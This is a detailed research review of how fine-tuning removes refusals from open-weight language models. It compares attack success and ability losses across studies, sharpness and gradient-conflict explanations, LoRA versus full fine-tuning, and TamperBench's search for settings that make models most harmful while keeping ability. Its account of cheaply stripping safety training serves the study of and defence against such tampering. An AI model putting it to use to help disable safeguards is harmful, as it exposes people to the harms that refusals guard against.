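Nearly all the loss of refusals came with the first 100 examples. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 100 lowered attack success slightly in five of the six cases, much as extra passes over Alpaca had done for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. MMLU scores kept falling, and with 5,000 examples the Llama models were close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues attribute the later decline to catastrophic forgetting. After 100 examples, the Qwen models had lost most of their refusals but kept at least 93% of their MMLU score, while the Llama models had already lost a good deal of both.

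Scores on the other ability tests fell less steeply. The released Llama went from 83.7% to 75.3% and then 72.6% on BoolQ, and from 82.2% to 70.4% and then 55.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It still answered more than half of the ARC-Easy questions while doing little better than guessing on MMLU, possibly because the two tests are scored differently. The test software that Guo and colleagues used normally scores MMLU by the probability of the answer's letter and ARC-Easy by the probability of the answer's text. A model that no longer linked options to their letters would do badly on MMLU even if it still knew the answers, so the MMLU scores may overstate how much Llama forgot.

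Guo and colleagues contrast the 85.7% attack success rate with a fall of about 10% on SciQ, another science test. The SciQ figure comes from different models, copies of Llama and Qwen that the researchers trained first on the test's subject matter and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen, relative drops of 14.9% and 4.9%, which average to about 10%. On MUSE-News, which tests recall of news articles, the drops were 13.9% and 3.8%. The Llama version that reached 85.7% attack success lost 21.1% of its MMLU score. With a utility limit of 10% on MMLU, all three Qwen models would pass after 100 examples and all three Llama models would fail.

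The loss of refusals is well supported. When the 100 examples came from Dolly instead of Alpaca, attack success ended between 64.5% and 79.6% for the six models. For a Llama model that had learned to refuse through preference training, attack success rose from 0% to 67.0%. The Llama version trained on 10,000 safety examples refused 90.5% of the StrongREJECT prompts before fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples and 47.0% after, close to the released Llama's 44.8%. On that test, the fine-tuning therefore undid the extra safety training but did not lower the refusal rate below that of the released model.

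### How a weight change alters the output

To compare refusing with other skills, one needs to know how much a given change in the weights alters the model's answers. Let p be the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers before the change, and q the probabilities after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap between them:

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Now let d be the list of changes to all the weights. With no change, the divergence is at its minimum, so its slope there is zero, as at the bottom of a bowl. What matters for a small change is how steeply the sides of the bowl curve upwards:

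KL ≈ ½ d′Fd

Here d′ is d written as a row, and F is the Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. For each answer the model might give, the gradient g of the answer's log probability shows how strongly each weight affects that answer. Multiplying each entry of g by every entry of g gives a table, and F is the average of these tables over the model's answers.

The formula simplifies along F's eigenvectors, which are a set of perpendicular directions. A step of length a along one of them shifts the output by ½λa², where λ is the eigenvalue, or curvature, of that direction. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

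In a model with only two weights, the curvature for refusing might be 9 along the first weight and 1 along the second, while the curvature for science questions might be 5 along both.

| Change in the weights | Shift in refusals | Shift in science answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 along the first | ½ × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045 | ½ × 5 × 0.01 = 0.025 |
| 0.1 along the second | ½ × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 | ½ × 5 × 0.01 = 0.025 |
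| 0.1 along both | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Refusing is concentrated in one direction, but this alone does not make it more fragile. A step along both weights shifts the two skills equally, and a step along the second hardly affects refusals. Training weakens refusals more only if it moves the model along the first weight, or if the curvature along that weight increases.

Guo and colleagues measured increases of 11.2 times for refusing and 1.2 times for science in the last layer. In this example, those factors would raise the first curvature from 9 to 100.8 for refusing and from 5 to 6 for science. The same step of 0.1 along the first weight would then shift refusals by 0.504 and science answers by 0.030. If the model can only refuse or comply, and at first refuses 99% of the time, the earlier shift of 0.045 towards compliance would leave it refusing about 93% of the time, and a shift of 0.504 would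 leave it refusing about 57% of the time. A science answer that had a probability of 99% would still have about 94% after a shift of 0.030.

### Sharpness in the last layers

For 8 billion weights, F would have 8 billion rows, so Guo and colleagues estimated it separately for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 SciQ questions paired with the right answers. They first measured how much of the curvature lay in the top direction, counting only the 64 largest eigenvalues of each matrix. Both skills were concentrated in a few directions, and refusing was somewhat more concentrated. Before the extra safety training, the top direction's share was 0.491 for refusals and 0.271 for SciQ. In the second-to-last layer, it was 0.718 for refusals and 0.223 for SciQ. The gap was smaller for the top five directions together, which had 0.657 of the curvature for refusals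 and 0.516 for SciQ. By another measure, refusals had 8 important directions and SciQ had 11.

The extra safety training then reduced the sharpness for refusals by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it in the final ones. The increase was in the matrix that writes the result of each layer's feed-forward network back into the model's running state. In the last layer, this matrix became 11.2 times as sharp for refusals and 1.2 times as sharp for SciQ. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises a harmful request, but that fine-tuning disturbs output routing, their term for the last stage of processing, which would normally turn this recognition into a refusal.

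The way the researchers estimated F complicates this reading. The formula requires the model's own answers, but they used fixed refusals. When a refusal is almost certain, the gradient of its log probability is close to zero, and the gradient usually grows as the refusal becomes less likely. Sharpness measured this way therefore tends to fall as a model learns to refuse and rise as it stops refusing. Some of the 11.2-fold rise may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. But this would not explain why the rise is confined to the last layers, and that pattern remains the best evidence for the researchers' account.

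There is also the question of why ordinary training would move the weights in the few directions that matter for refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive the same formula and apply it to a step of length a in a random direction. With n weights, the expected shift is

a² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

The study attributes the loss of refusals to the curved path that fine-tuning takes through the weights. Refusals depend on a handful of sharp directions, in which small changes do a lot of damage. In a model with billions of weights, a random step barely moves the weights along these directions, so this concentration should protect refusals. But the gradient changes as the weights move, which can bend the path towards the sharp directions even if it started at a right angle to them. Under the study's assumptions, the distance moved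 in those directions early in training grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage at least with the fourth power, so doubling the training time would multiply the minimum damage by 16. The researchers could not measure the bending in real models because it would have taken too much computation, so this part of the explanation is still only theory.

Guo and colleagues also tried adaptive sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. With 100 examples, attack success on the released Qwen was 32.7%, compared with 63.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and MMLU was 73.3% rather than 69.7%. The released Llama improved less, to 63.3% attack success and 59.6% on MMLU. With 5,000 examples, attack success was about as high as after ordinary fine-tuning. The result fits the sharpness account, but a general reduction in damage could also explain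 it, because the method protected ability as well as refusals. LoRA also protected both in this study.

### Swapping activations and restoring refusals

If fine-tuning disturbs only the last stage, signs of refusal should remain in earlier layers. Guo and colleagues converted the model's state after each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the highest-scoring refusal word with the highest-scoring compliant one. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

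They then tested this by activation patching, which means copying one model's internal state into another. They ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after fine-tuning. At the point where the reply begins, they replaced the fine-tuned model's state after a given layer with the original model's. Doing this after the last layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing that fine-tuning had removed. The reverse swap made the original model prefer to comply.

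The 96.9% is weak evidence about which layer caused the change, because copying the state after the last layer nearly copies the output regardless. Only a normalisation and one matrix separate that state from the probabilities of the next token. Swaps at earlier layers are more informative. They had less effect, and the effect grew with depth, as one would expect if the switching happens mostly in the later layers.

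Refusals also came back quickly. Training on ten safety examples returned attack success to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example fine-tuning. Even without further training, starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% for the Llama version with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000. The phrase doesn't teach the model which requests are harmful, but it also works on base models, so its effect is weaker evidence than the recovery after ten examples.

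General ability did not come back with the refusals. When 50 safety examples followed training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, MMLU rose only from 30.6% to 32.7% for the first of these Llama versions and from 27.6% to 28.1% for the second. The second version's BoolQ score fell from 66.5% to 55.8%. Even if the MMLU loss also came only from a disturbed last stage, safety examples would not be the way to repair it, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether a few MMLU-style questions would work. Their experiment shows that refusals are easy to restore, but not how permanent the loss of ability is.

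### Safety training that reaches only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the model's outputs. They call safety training shallow when it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, as it did in their comparison of base and chat models. Llama 2-Chat 7B began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI instructions with one of two stock apologies or refusals. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time.

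Refusals are easy to remove because the training loss pushes hardest on improbable words. For a token with probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for that token is −(1 − p). If a safety-trained model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001, the slope has a size of 0.999. For a later word with a probability of 0.9, the size is only 0.1. Training on a harmful example therefore puts most pressure on the opening. The later text was already fairly probable, so it puts less pressure on the weights behind the model's other skills.

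Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples. The gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were largest for the first few tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the loss so that the probabilities of the first five tokens could not change much. Attack success after training on harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the normal loss. For identity-shifting examples, it was 8.1% instead of 79.5%. The model could still learn ordinary tasks under the modified loss, although its accuracy on GSM8K after training on maths problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation between lost refusals and sharpness, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect nearly disappeared.

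The two accounts are compatible. Guo and colleagues describe where in the network the decision to refuse is made, and Qi, Panda and colleagues describe where in the reply it is made. Guo and colleagues made their swaps at the position of the first token, so their patching results concern the same decision.

### How little safety training changes the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how safety training changes a model. Most of their experiments used a model with about three million weights and an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and object counted as unsafe. They safety-trained the model using three methods and subtracted the original weight matrices from the new ones.

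The difference, ΔW, was small. For unsafe inputs it added a signal in directions that the original matrix hardly used, and it had almost no effect on safe inputs. The researchers built models with the weights W + αΔW, where α = 0 gives the model before safety training and α = 1 the model after it. Raising α increasingly changed how the model treated unsafe inputs but left its behaviour on safe ones almost unchanged. If safety training is an addition of this kind, a model can lose it and keep its other skills.

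This is less certain for large models. Jain and colleagues repeated some measurements on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found similar patterns, but they compared the base models with the chat versions, which differ in everything learned in post-training, not just refusals. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that a search for directions in the weights or activations that affect only safety found none. If refusing shares its directions with other skills, removing it can damage them too. The shared directions may matter more for refusing than for anything else, which would agree with the modest difference in concentration that Guo and colleagues found.

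### Gradient conflict

The main rival explanation concerns the training examples. Each example has a gradient, and so does the loss for refusing harmful requests. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, a step that improves the model on the example makes it worse at refusing. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

A negative cosine means the gradients conflict. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a cosine of 0.02 for purely ordinary training data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. The angle therefore grew from 89 to 99 degrees, which is notable because two unrelated gradients with billions of entries would be almost exactly at right angles. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence for fine-tuning services, also reports conflict in a large fraction of training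 steps.

By this account, ordinary data removes refusals because some examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked the Alpaca examples by whether their gradients were closer to those of harmful answers or of refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 7B on the 100 examples closest to the harmful answers gave an attack success rate of 66.5%, about the same as 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). A random 100 gave 13.0%, and the 100 at the other end of the ranking gave 3.8%.

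Guo and colleagues repeated this kind of selection on Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict still produced attack success rates of 52.7% for the released model and 54.2% and 54.6% for the two versions with extra safety training. Random examples produced rates of 76.2%, 83.0% and 63.4%, respectively. When the researchers ranked examples with a different method, the low-conflict ones produced rates between 61.8% and 70.6%, in one case higher than the random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how many refusals a model loses, but that refusals can collapse without it.

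The first ranking in this test may have failed to find the harmless examples. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the ranking used only similarity to harmful examples. Earlier, He and colleagues had tried the same method, and the 100 examples at the bottom of their list gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, almost the same as in the new study. The rate dropped to 3.8% only when they also took similarity to refusals into account. The second ranking is better evidence, but it shows only that the selected examples had less conflict than others, and they may still have had some.

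The importance of conflict also seems to vary between models. Springer and colleagues used full fine-tuning on two small models and had a language model rate the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average was 1.8 after 100 random Alpaca examples, 3.7 after 100 selected by their gradients and 4.5 after harmful ones. For Qwen3 1.7B, the averages were 2.9, 3.7 and 4.0. The choice of examples mattered less for Qwen than for Llama, because Qwen lost many refusals with all three datasets.

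The conflict and sharpness explanations are compatible. The shift ½ d′Fd depends on both the curvature F and the direction of the change d, and the training data largely determines that direction. The evidence suggests that refusals are easy to disturb and that conflicting examples disturb them faster.

### From ordinary examples to harmful ones

Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune on harmful or identity-shifting examples, so their ability scores do not directly measure how much ability a model loses when someone deliberately removes its safety training. Refusals also disappear early in training on harmful data. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw this within six updates. Refusals can also be restored quickly after such training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmful examples, which raised attack success from 1.5% to 95.5%. Training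 the model on a single refusal then lowered the rate to 0%. After training on identity-shifting examples, a single refusal lowered it from 84.5% to 0%. The same treatment returned Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to slightly below their original rates of 23.6% and 12.1%.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples probably does not cause such large MMLU losses. In the 2023 experiments by Yang and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the MMLU scores of the seven models listed earlier by at most 0.5 points. The released Llama 3.1 lost 13.6 points after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. Harmful examples conflict directly with refusing, so they may remove refusals with smaller changes to the weights. But the experiments also differed in their models and training settings, including the learning rate, which alone can have a large effect.

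Fine-tuning on ordinary examples does not have to reduce general ability much either. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on a set of database queries, and its MMLU score went from 45.81% to 45.78% while attack success rose from 0% to 15.4%. GPT-4.1's MMLU score went from 86.45% to 86.40%, and its attack success rose from 0% to 12.4%. Both models kept most of their refusals, so their safety training was not fully removed, but the results show that further training does not always reduce general ability by 10% or 20%.

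Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, mainly in English, and did not examine reinforcement learning as a method of safety training. In these models, refusals were mostly gone after 100 examples, but general ability kept falling up to 5,000. An experiment that keeps training long after refusals have gone will therefore count damage that was not needed to remove them.

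## Six fine-tuning methods compared on four models

Guo and colleagues mostly used full fine-tuning, on examples with no harmful content. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that wrote *Safety at One Shot*) used harmful examples to remove refusals deliberately, and compared six training methods that need less compute on four models. LoRA lowered the models' average ability by 8.3%. Another method removed more refusals but lowered ability by only 1.4%, so removing safety training does not have to reduce ability as much as LoRA did.

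The four models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Zhipu AI's GLM-4 9B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 390 harmful questions in 13 categories, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. To measure the attack success rate, the researchers put 1,900 other harmful questions to each model, and three language models voted on whether each answer was unsafe. The vote matched human labels on 84% of 200 sampled answers. The ability score is the unweighted average of the scores on four tests, MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ and PIQA.

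### What the six methods train

Like LoRA, the other five methods freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. QLoRA works like LoRA but first compresses the frozen weights to four bits each to save memory. AdaLoRA scores the components of each low-rank addition during training and drops the least useful ones, so the matrices that matter most end up with a higher rank. IA3 learns lists of multipliers for some of the model's activations instead of adding matrices, so it can only make existing signals stronger or weaker.

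These four methods teach the model to imitate the harmful answers. The other two use preference training. Safety training normally labels the refusal as the better answer, but Zhang and colleagues reversed the labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the original model's probabilities as the reference point. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) needs no reference model and adds a preference term to the ordinary imitation loss. The researchers left out reinforcement learning because of its cost.

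### Lost ability against lost refusals

The table shows averages over the four models. The last column leaves out GSM8K, for reasons given below.

| Method | Attack success rate | Average ability | Relative drop | Relative drop without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 28.8% | 74.66 | – | – |
| LoRA | 59.0% | 68.50 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| QLoRA | 54.6% | 69.87 | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| AdaLoRA | 50.1% | 73.95 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
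| IA3 | 36.0% | 74.35 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 41.6% | 75.69 | gain of 1.4% | gain of 0.1% |
| ORPO | 75.4% | 73.61 | 1.4% | 2.0% |

IA3 appears to cause almost no loss of general ability, but it raised the attack success rate by only 7 percentage points, and a method that barely changes a model has little opportunity to damage it. The same applies to a lesser degree to DPO, which added 13 points. DPO rewards the model for preferring one answer to another but never trains it directly to write the harmful one. When Zhang and colleagues traced a single harmful request through the layers of Gemma 2, they found that DPO had replaced the apology with hesitation rather than an answer.

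LoRA and ORPO removed about equally many refusals on average from three of the four models, but LoRA reduced ability much more. The average attack success rate on those three models rose from 37.7% to 75.7% with LoRA and to 74.1% with ORPO, while average ability fell by 9.8% with LoRA and 1.3% with ORPO. These averages exclude Gemma 2, which would distort them because it kept most of its refusals under every method except ORPO.

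Two further results suggest that the training itself, not the loss of refusals, reduced the models' ability under LoRA. Gemma 2 lost 3.9% of its ability under LoRA, even though it still gave unsafe answers to only 8.9% of the harmful questions. The researchers also used LoRA to teach refusals to a version of Llama 3.1 that had been altered with IA3. Its ability score fell from 77.52 to 55.78, a relative drop of 28%, far more than any model lost when the training was meant to remove refusals.

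It would be premature to conclude that ORPO is a gentler method. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate almost seven times as high for the four imitation methods as for the two preference methods. ORPO trained the same kind of low-rank addition as LoRA, and its loss includes LoRA's, so the lower learning rate might explain the whole difference in cost. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much a model can forget in one training step. The bound is proportional to

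learning rate × √(training loss)

At the same training loss, a learning rate seven times as high allows up to seven times as much forgetting per step, but a model can forget less than that. AdaLoRA, for example, used the same high learning rate as LoRA and raised attack success on Llama 3.1 slightly further (to 76.0%, against 73.6% for LoRA), yet the model's ability score rose by a point.

When the researchers varied the number of training examples, LoRA's attack success rate stopped rising long before the full 390, so some of the loss in general ability may have come after the models had already stopped refusing.

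### Which tests fell

Llama 3.1 had the largest relative drop under LoRA:

(76.40 − 67.71) / 76.40 = 8.69 / 76.40 = 11.4%

GLM-4 lost almost as much. Both models would fail a utility limit of 10% on this average, while Mistral and Gemma 2 would pass. The table gives the scores before and after LoRA.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BoolQ | PIQA | Relative drop in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4 → 62.7 | 75.0 → 68.8 | 85.2 → 66.1 | 78.0 → 73.2 | 11.4% |
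| Mistral | 61.4 → 54.5 | 50.0 → 48.4 | 79.7 → 84.0 | 74.5 → 61.8 | 6.3% |
| GLM-4 | 69.1 → 64.7 | 70.3 → 60.9 | 89.2 → 84.2 | 84.3 → 68.1 | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 72.7 → 71.2 | 76.6 → 71.9 | 88.0 → 83.4 | 73.2 → 72.0 | 3.9% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses under LoRA and QLoRA mainly to Llama 3.1's lower scores on GSM8K and BoolQ, which they explain by weaker instruction following. After LoRA training, 21.62% of Llama's answers on BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, did not follow the required format, and the marking program made errors on them.

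Formatting errors could explain nearly all of Llama's 19-point fall on BoolQ. The scoring program could read only 78.38% of the fine-tuned model's answers. If it marked the rest wrong, the model's score of 66.12% means it got 84.4% of the readable answers right, close to the original model's 85.2%. Replacing the BoolQ score with 84.4% would reduce Llama's relative drop on the four-test average from 11.4% to 5.4%. A person reading the answers might not notice this kind of damage, but it would matter in a program that passes the model's output to other software.

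The explanation does not account for the rest of the table. Llama's losses on GSM8K and BoolQ make up only about a quarter of the points the four models lost under LoRA. GLM-4's average fell by slightly more points than Llama's, even though the researchers say they did not see the format problem in the other models. The largest average fall was on PIQA, where guessing would score about 50% because each question has two options. Mistral lost 52% of its advantage over guessing, and GLM-4 lost 47%. MMLU scores fell for all four models. Either the format problem was more widespread than the researchers thought, or these models became worse at choosing the right answer. A direct test of instruction following, such as IFEval, would have helped tell which, but the study did not include one.

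The GSM8K scores are too imprecise to be useful. Each is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers used 64 of the test's questions. Llama's fall from 75.0 to 68.8 would then amount to four questions, and the standard error of a single score near 75 is more than 5 points. The apparent gain from DPO is also doubtful, because almost all of it comes from GSM8K, including eight extra correct answers from Mistral, and the average on the other three tests barely changed. The gain is therefore weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that removing safety training may have restored abilities that the training had restricted.

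### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

Zhang and colleagues also removed refusals with full fine-tuning, but reported only the attack success rate, which averaged 71.1%. On Llama 3.1 the rate was 73.7%, almost the same as the 73.6% with LoRA, while on Gemma 2 it was 51.3%, compared with 8.9% with LoRA. Because they reported no ability scores for full fine-tuning, the best evidence on which of the two methods damages ability more comes from research on catastrophic forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning.

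The expectation that LoRA protects older skills comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on code or maths, then measured its average score on three unrelated tests of common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, the average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. Guessing would give about 0.33, so the fully fine-tuned model beat chance by less than half as much as the LoRA model did.

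LoRA forgot less partly because it had learned less. The model trained with LoRA at rank 64 solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. But at rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the programming problems and still forgot less. The advantage nearly vanished on maths, where LoRA at rank 256 averaged 0.567 on the unrelated tests and full fine-tuning averaged 0.559. Full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better there.

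*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes the general conclusion. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned best, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate learns less and also forgets less. The 2026 paper tests a range of rates on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, using the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as in pretraining. There was always a fully fine-tuned version that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

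The argument that LoRA forgets less because it learns less is also weak for safety removal, because the datasets are so small. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if its learning rate is about ten times as high. The paper measured learning, not forgetting, but LoRA can easily learn a few hundred examples, so its limited capacity is unlikely to protect the model's general ability.

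Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause inside the weight matrices. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ:

W = σ₁u₁v₁′ + σ₂u₂v₂′ + …

Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong parts. LoRA often added strong new parts, called intruder dimensions, whose directions had a low cosine with every direction in the original matrix. To test whether these cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each fine-tuned matrix by replacing σ with λσ, where λ = 1 changes nothing and λ = 0 removes the part. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, setting λ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the maths test by only 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect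 is specific to intruder dimensions.

LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of these experiments, even when both learned the new task equally well. The exceptions were high learning rates, which produced more intruder dimensions, and training on several tasks in a row, where each task added new ones. Both are relevant to safety removal because LoRA normally needs a high learning rate, and a chat model has already gone through several rounds of post-training before anyone removes its refusals. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues saw intruder dimensions build up across tasks only when every round used LoRA.

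More recent comparisons disagree about which method forgets more:

- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model for classifying text, on a series of tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. This contradicts the result that Shuttleworth and colleagues got from training on tasks in a row. LoRA again learned less, with a final average accuracy of 59.5% against 64.5%.
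- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught new facts to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Both methods learned the same number of new MMLU answers, and the model then got 21.4% of its previously correct ones wrong with full fine-tuning and 20.1% with LoRA. On medical questions LoRA forgot slightly more.
- *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that a reasoning model did significantly worse on two programming tests after LoRA than after full fine-tuning.

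*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) is the closest counter-example to the results of Zhang and colleagues, although it is not about safety. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues trained the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 chat model on text that other language models had written from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. On five tests outside the training material, the average score fell from 68.8 to 66.9 with full fine-tuning and to 62.8 with LoRA, relative drops of 2.8% and 8.7%. With four times as much text, the drops were 6.8% and 11.2%. The model also learned the guidelines less well with LoRA.

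The gap between the methods was widest on IFEval, where the score fell from 79.7 to 75.8 with full fine-tuning and to 68.6 with LoRA. This supports the view that LoRA can weaken instruction following in particular. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that intruder dimensions are responsible, but they infer this from the pattern of scores, not from examining the weights.

LoRA forgets less in many ordinary settings, but either a high learning rate or long training on text unlike the original post-training data can cancel the benefit. These studies therefore do not support a fixed ranking of the two methods.

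### LoRA on 100 and 5,000 ordinary examples

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on safety-trained models. They repeated their fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA, using the same Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows the LoRA results in percent. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced MMLU scores by 32% to 59% in relative terms.

| Model | Attack success before → 100 → 5,000 | MMLU before → 100 → 5,000 | Relative drop in MMLU at 5,000 |
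|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 → 2.4 → 44.8 | 68.6 → 68.2 → 65.3 | 4.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 → 24.5 → 58.8 | 66.5 → 67.5 → 64.5 | 2.9% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 → 11.0 → 31.2 | 63.1 → 65.3 → 63.2 | none |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 → 4.5 → 9.1 | 74.3 → 74.2 → 71.7 | 3.5% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 → 0.1 → 21.2 | 74.0 → 74.1 → 71.6 | 3.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 → 2.5 → 16.7 | 73.7 → 73.8 → 70.5 | 4.3% |

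When the rank was limited, the models kept most of their refusals after 100 examples, whereas full fine-tuning had raised attack success to between 60% and 86%. The protection weakened as the dataset grew. Guo and colleagues conclude that limiting the rank slows the loss of refusals but cannot stop small changes from adding up. The evidence is much clearer for Llama than for Qwen, whose released version still had an attack success rate of 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

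Fine-tuning weakened refusals more than ability. The Llama version with 256 safety examples reached 58.8% attack success but lost only 2.9% of its MMLU score. With LoRA, the released Llama's score on ARC-Easy, the school science test, still fell from 82.2% to 76.1%. The comparison somewhat favours LoRA because its larger batches meant fewer weight updates (about 780 instead of 1,250 on the largest dataset), although its learning rate was four times as high.

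These small losses are hard to reconcile with the 11.4% that Llama 3.1 lost in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Both groups trained the same released model with LoRA, at the same learning rate and for five epochs. After training on 390 harmful examples, its MMLU score fell by 4.7 points and its BoolQ score by 19.1. After training on 5,000 ordinary examples, its MMLU score fell by 3.3 points and its BoolQ score rose by 2.5.

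The harmful examples may have done more damage, but the way answers were marked probably explains much of the difference on BoolQ. Guo and colleagues' software normally scores the probabilities of the possible answers, so format errors cannot lower the score. To separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the data and the marking, a study would need to compare LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same harmful examples, using the same ability test. TamperBench includes both methods.

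## TamperBench: how training settings change the loss

Most of the experiments so far used a single set of training settings for each method, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost ability came from those settings. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways and tried 40 different settings for most combinations. Every model had at least one version that answered most harmful requests and lost no more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. But when the researchers chose the most harmful version regardless of ability, one model lost more than two thirds of its score. Removing refusals therefore doesn't require a large loss, but badly chosen settings can cause one, and experiments on the learning rate help to explain why.

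### Forty runs for each model and method

The models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some are base models and some are chat models. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist modification.

Six of the nine methods train on harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning on a French translation, and three variants of LoRA that add fixed wording to every example. Two more train on ordinary book text, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. The last method adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

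Each fine-tuning run used 1,350 examples. Between runs, the learning rate could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 and the number of steps by a factor of up to 64. The learning rate schedule, the conversation format and, for LoRA, the rank also varied. A search program used the results of earlier runs to choose settings for the next one, based only on how high the StrongREJECT score was. The search did not cover the method that leaves the weights unchanged, because one run of it took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run.

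The researchers applied the utility limit after the search. From each set of 40 runs, they discarded the versions that had lost more than 10% of the original MMLU-Pro score and kept the most harmful of the rest. They gave no preference to smaller losses within the limit, so a version that scored 0.83 for harmfulness and lost 9% of its MMLU-Pro score would beat one that scored 0.82 and lost nothing. The results therefore show how harmful a model can become within the limit, but not how small the loss can be.

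### Results with and without the limit

All 21 models reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the limit. For the models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.85 across the methods meant to do harm. It refused about 10% of the requests, and its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness.

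These scores depend on the grader. GPT-4o-mini, which produced the figures above, gave the Llama model 0.74. A smaller model trained to predict StrongREJECT scores gave the same Llama model an average of 0.76, so the 0.74 is not directly comparable with scores from other set-ups.

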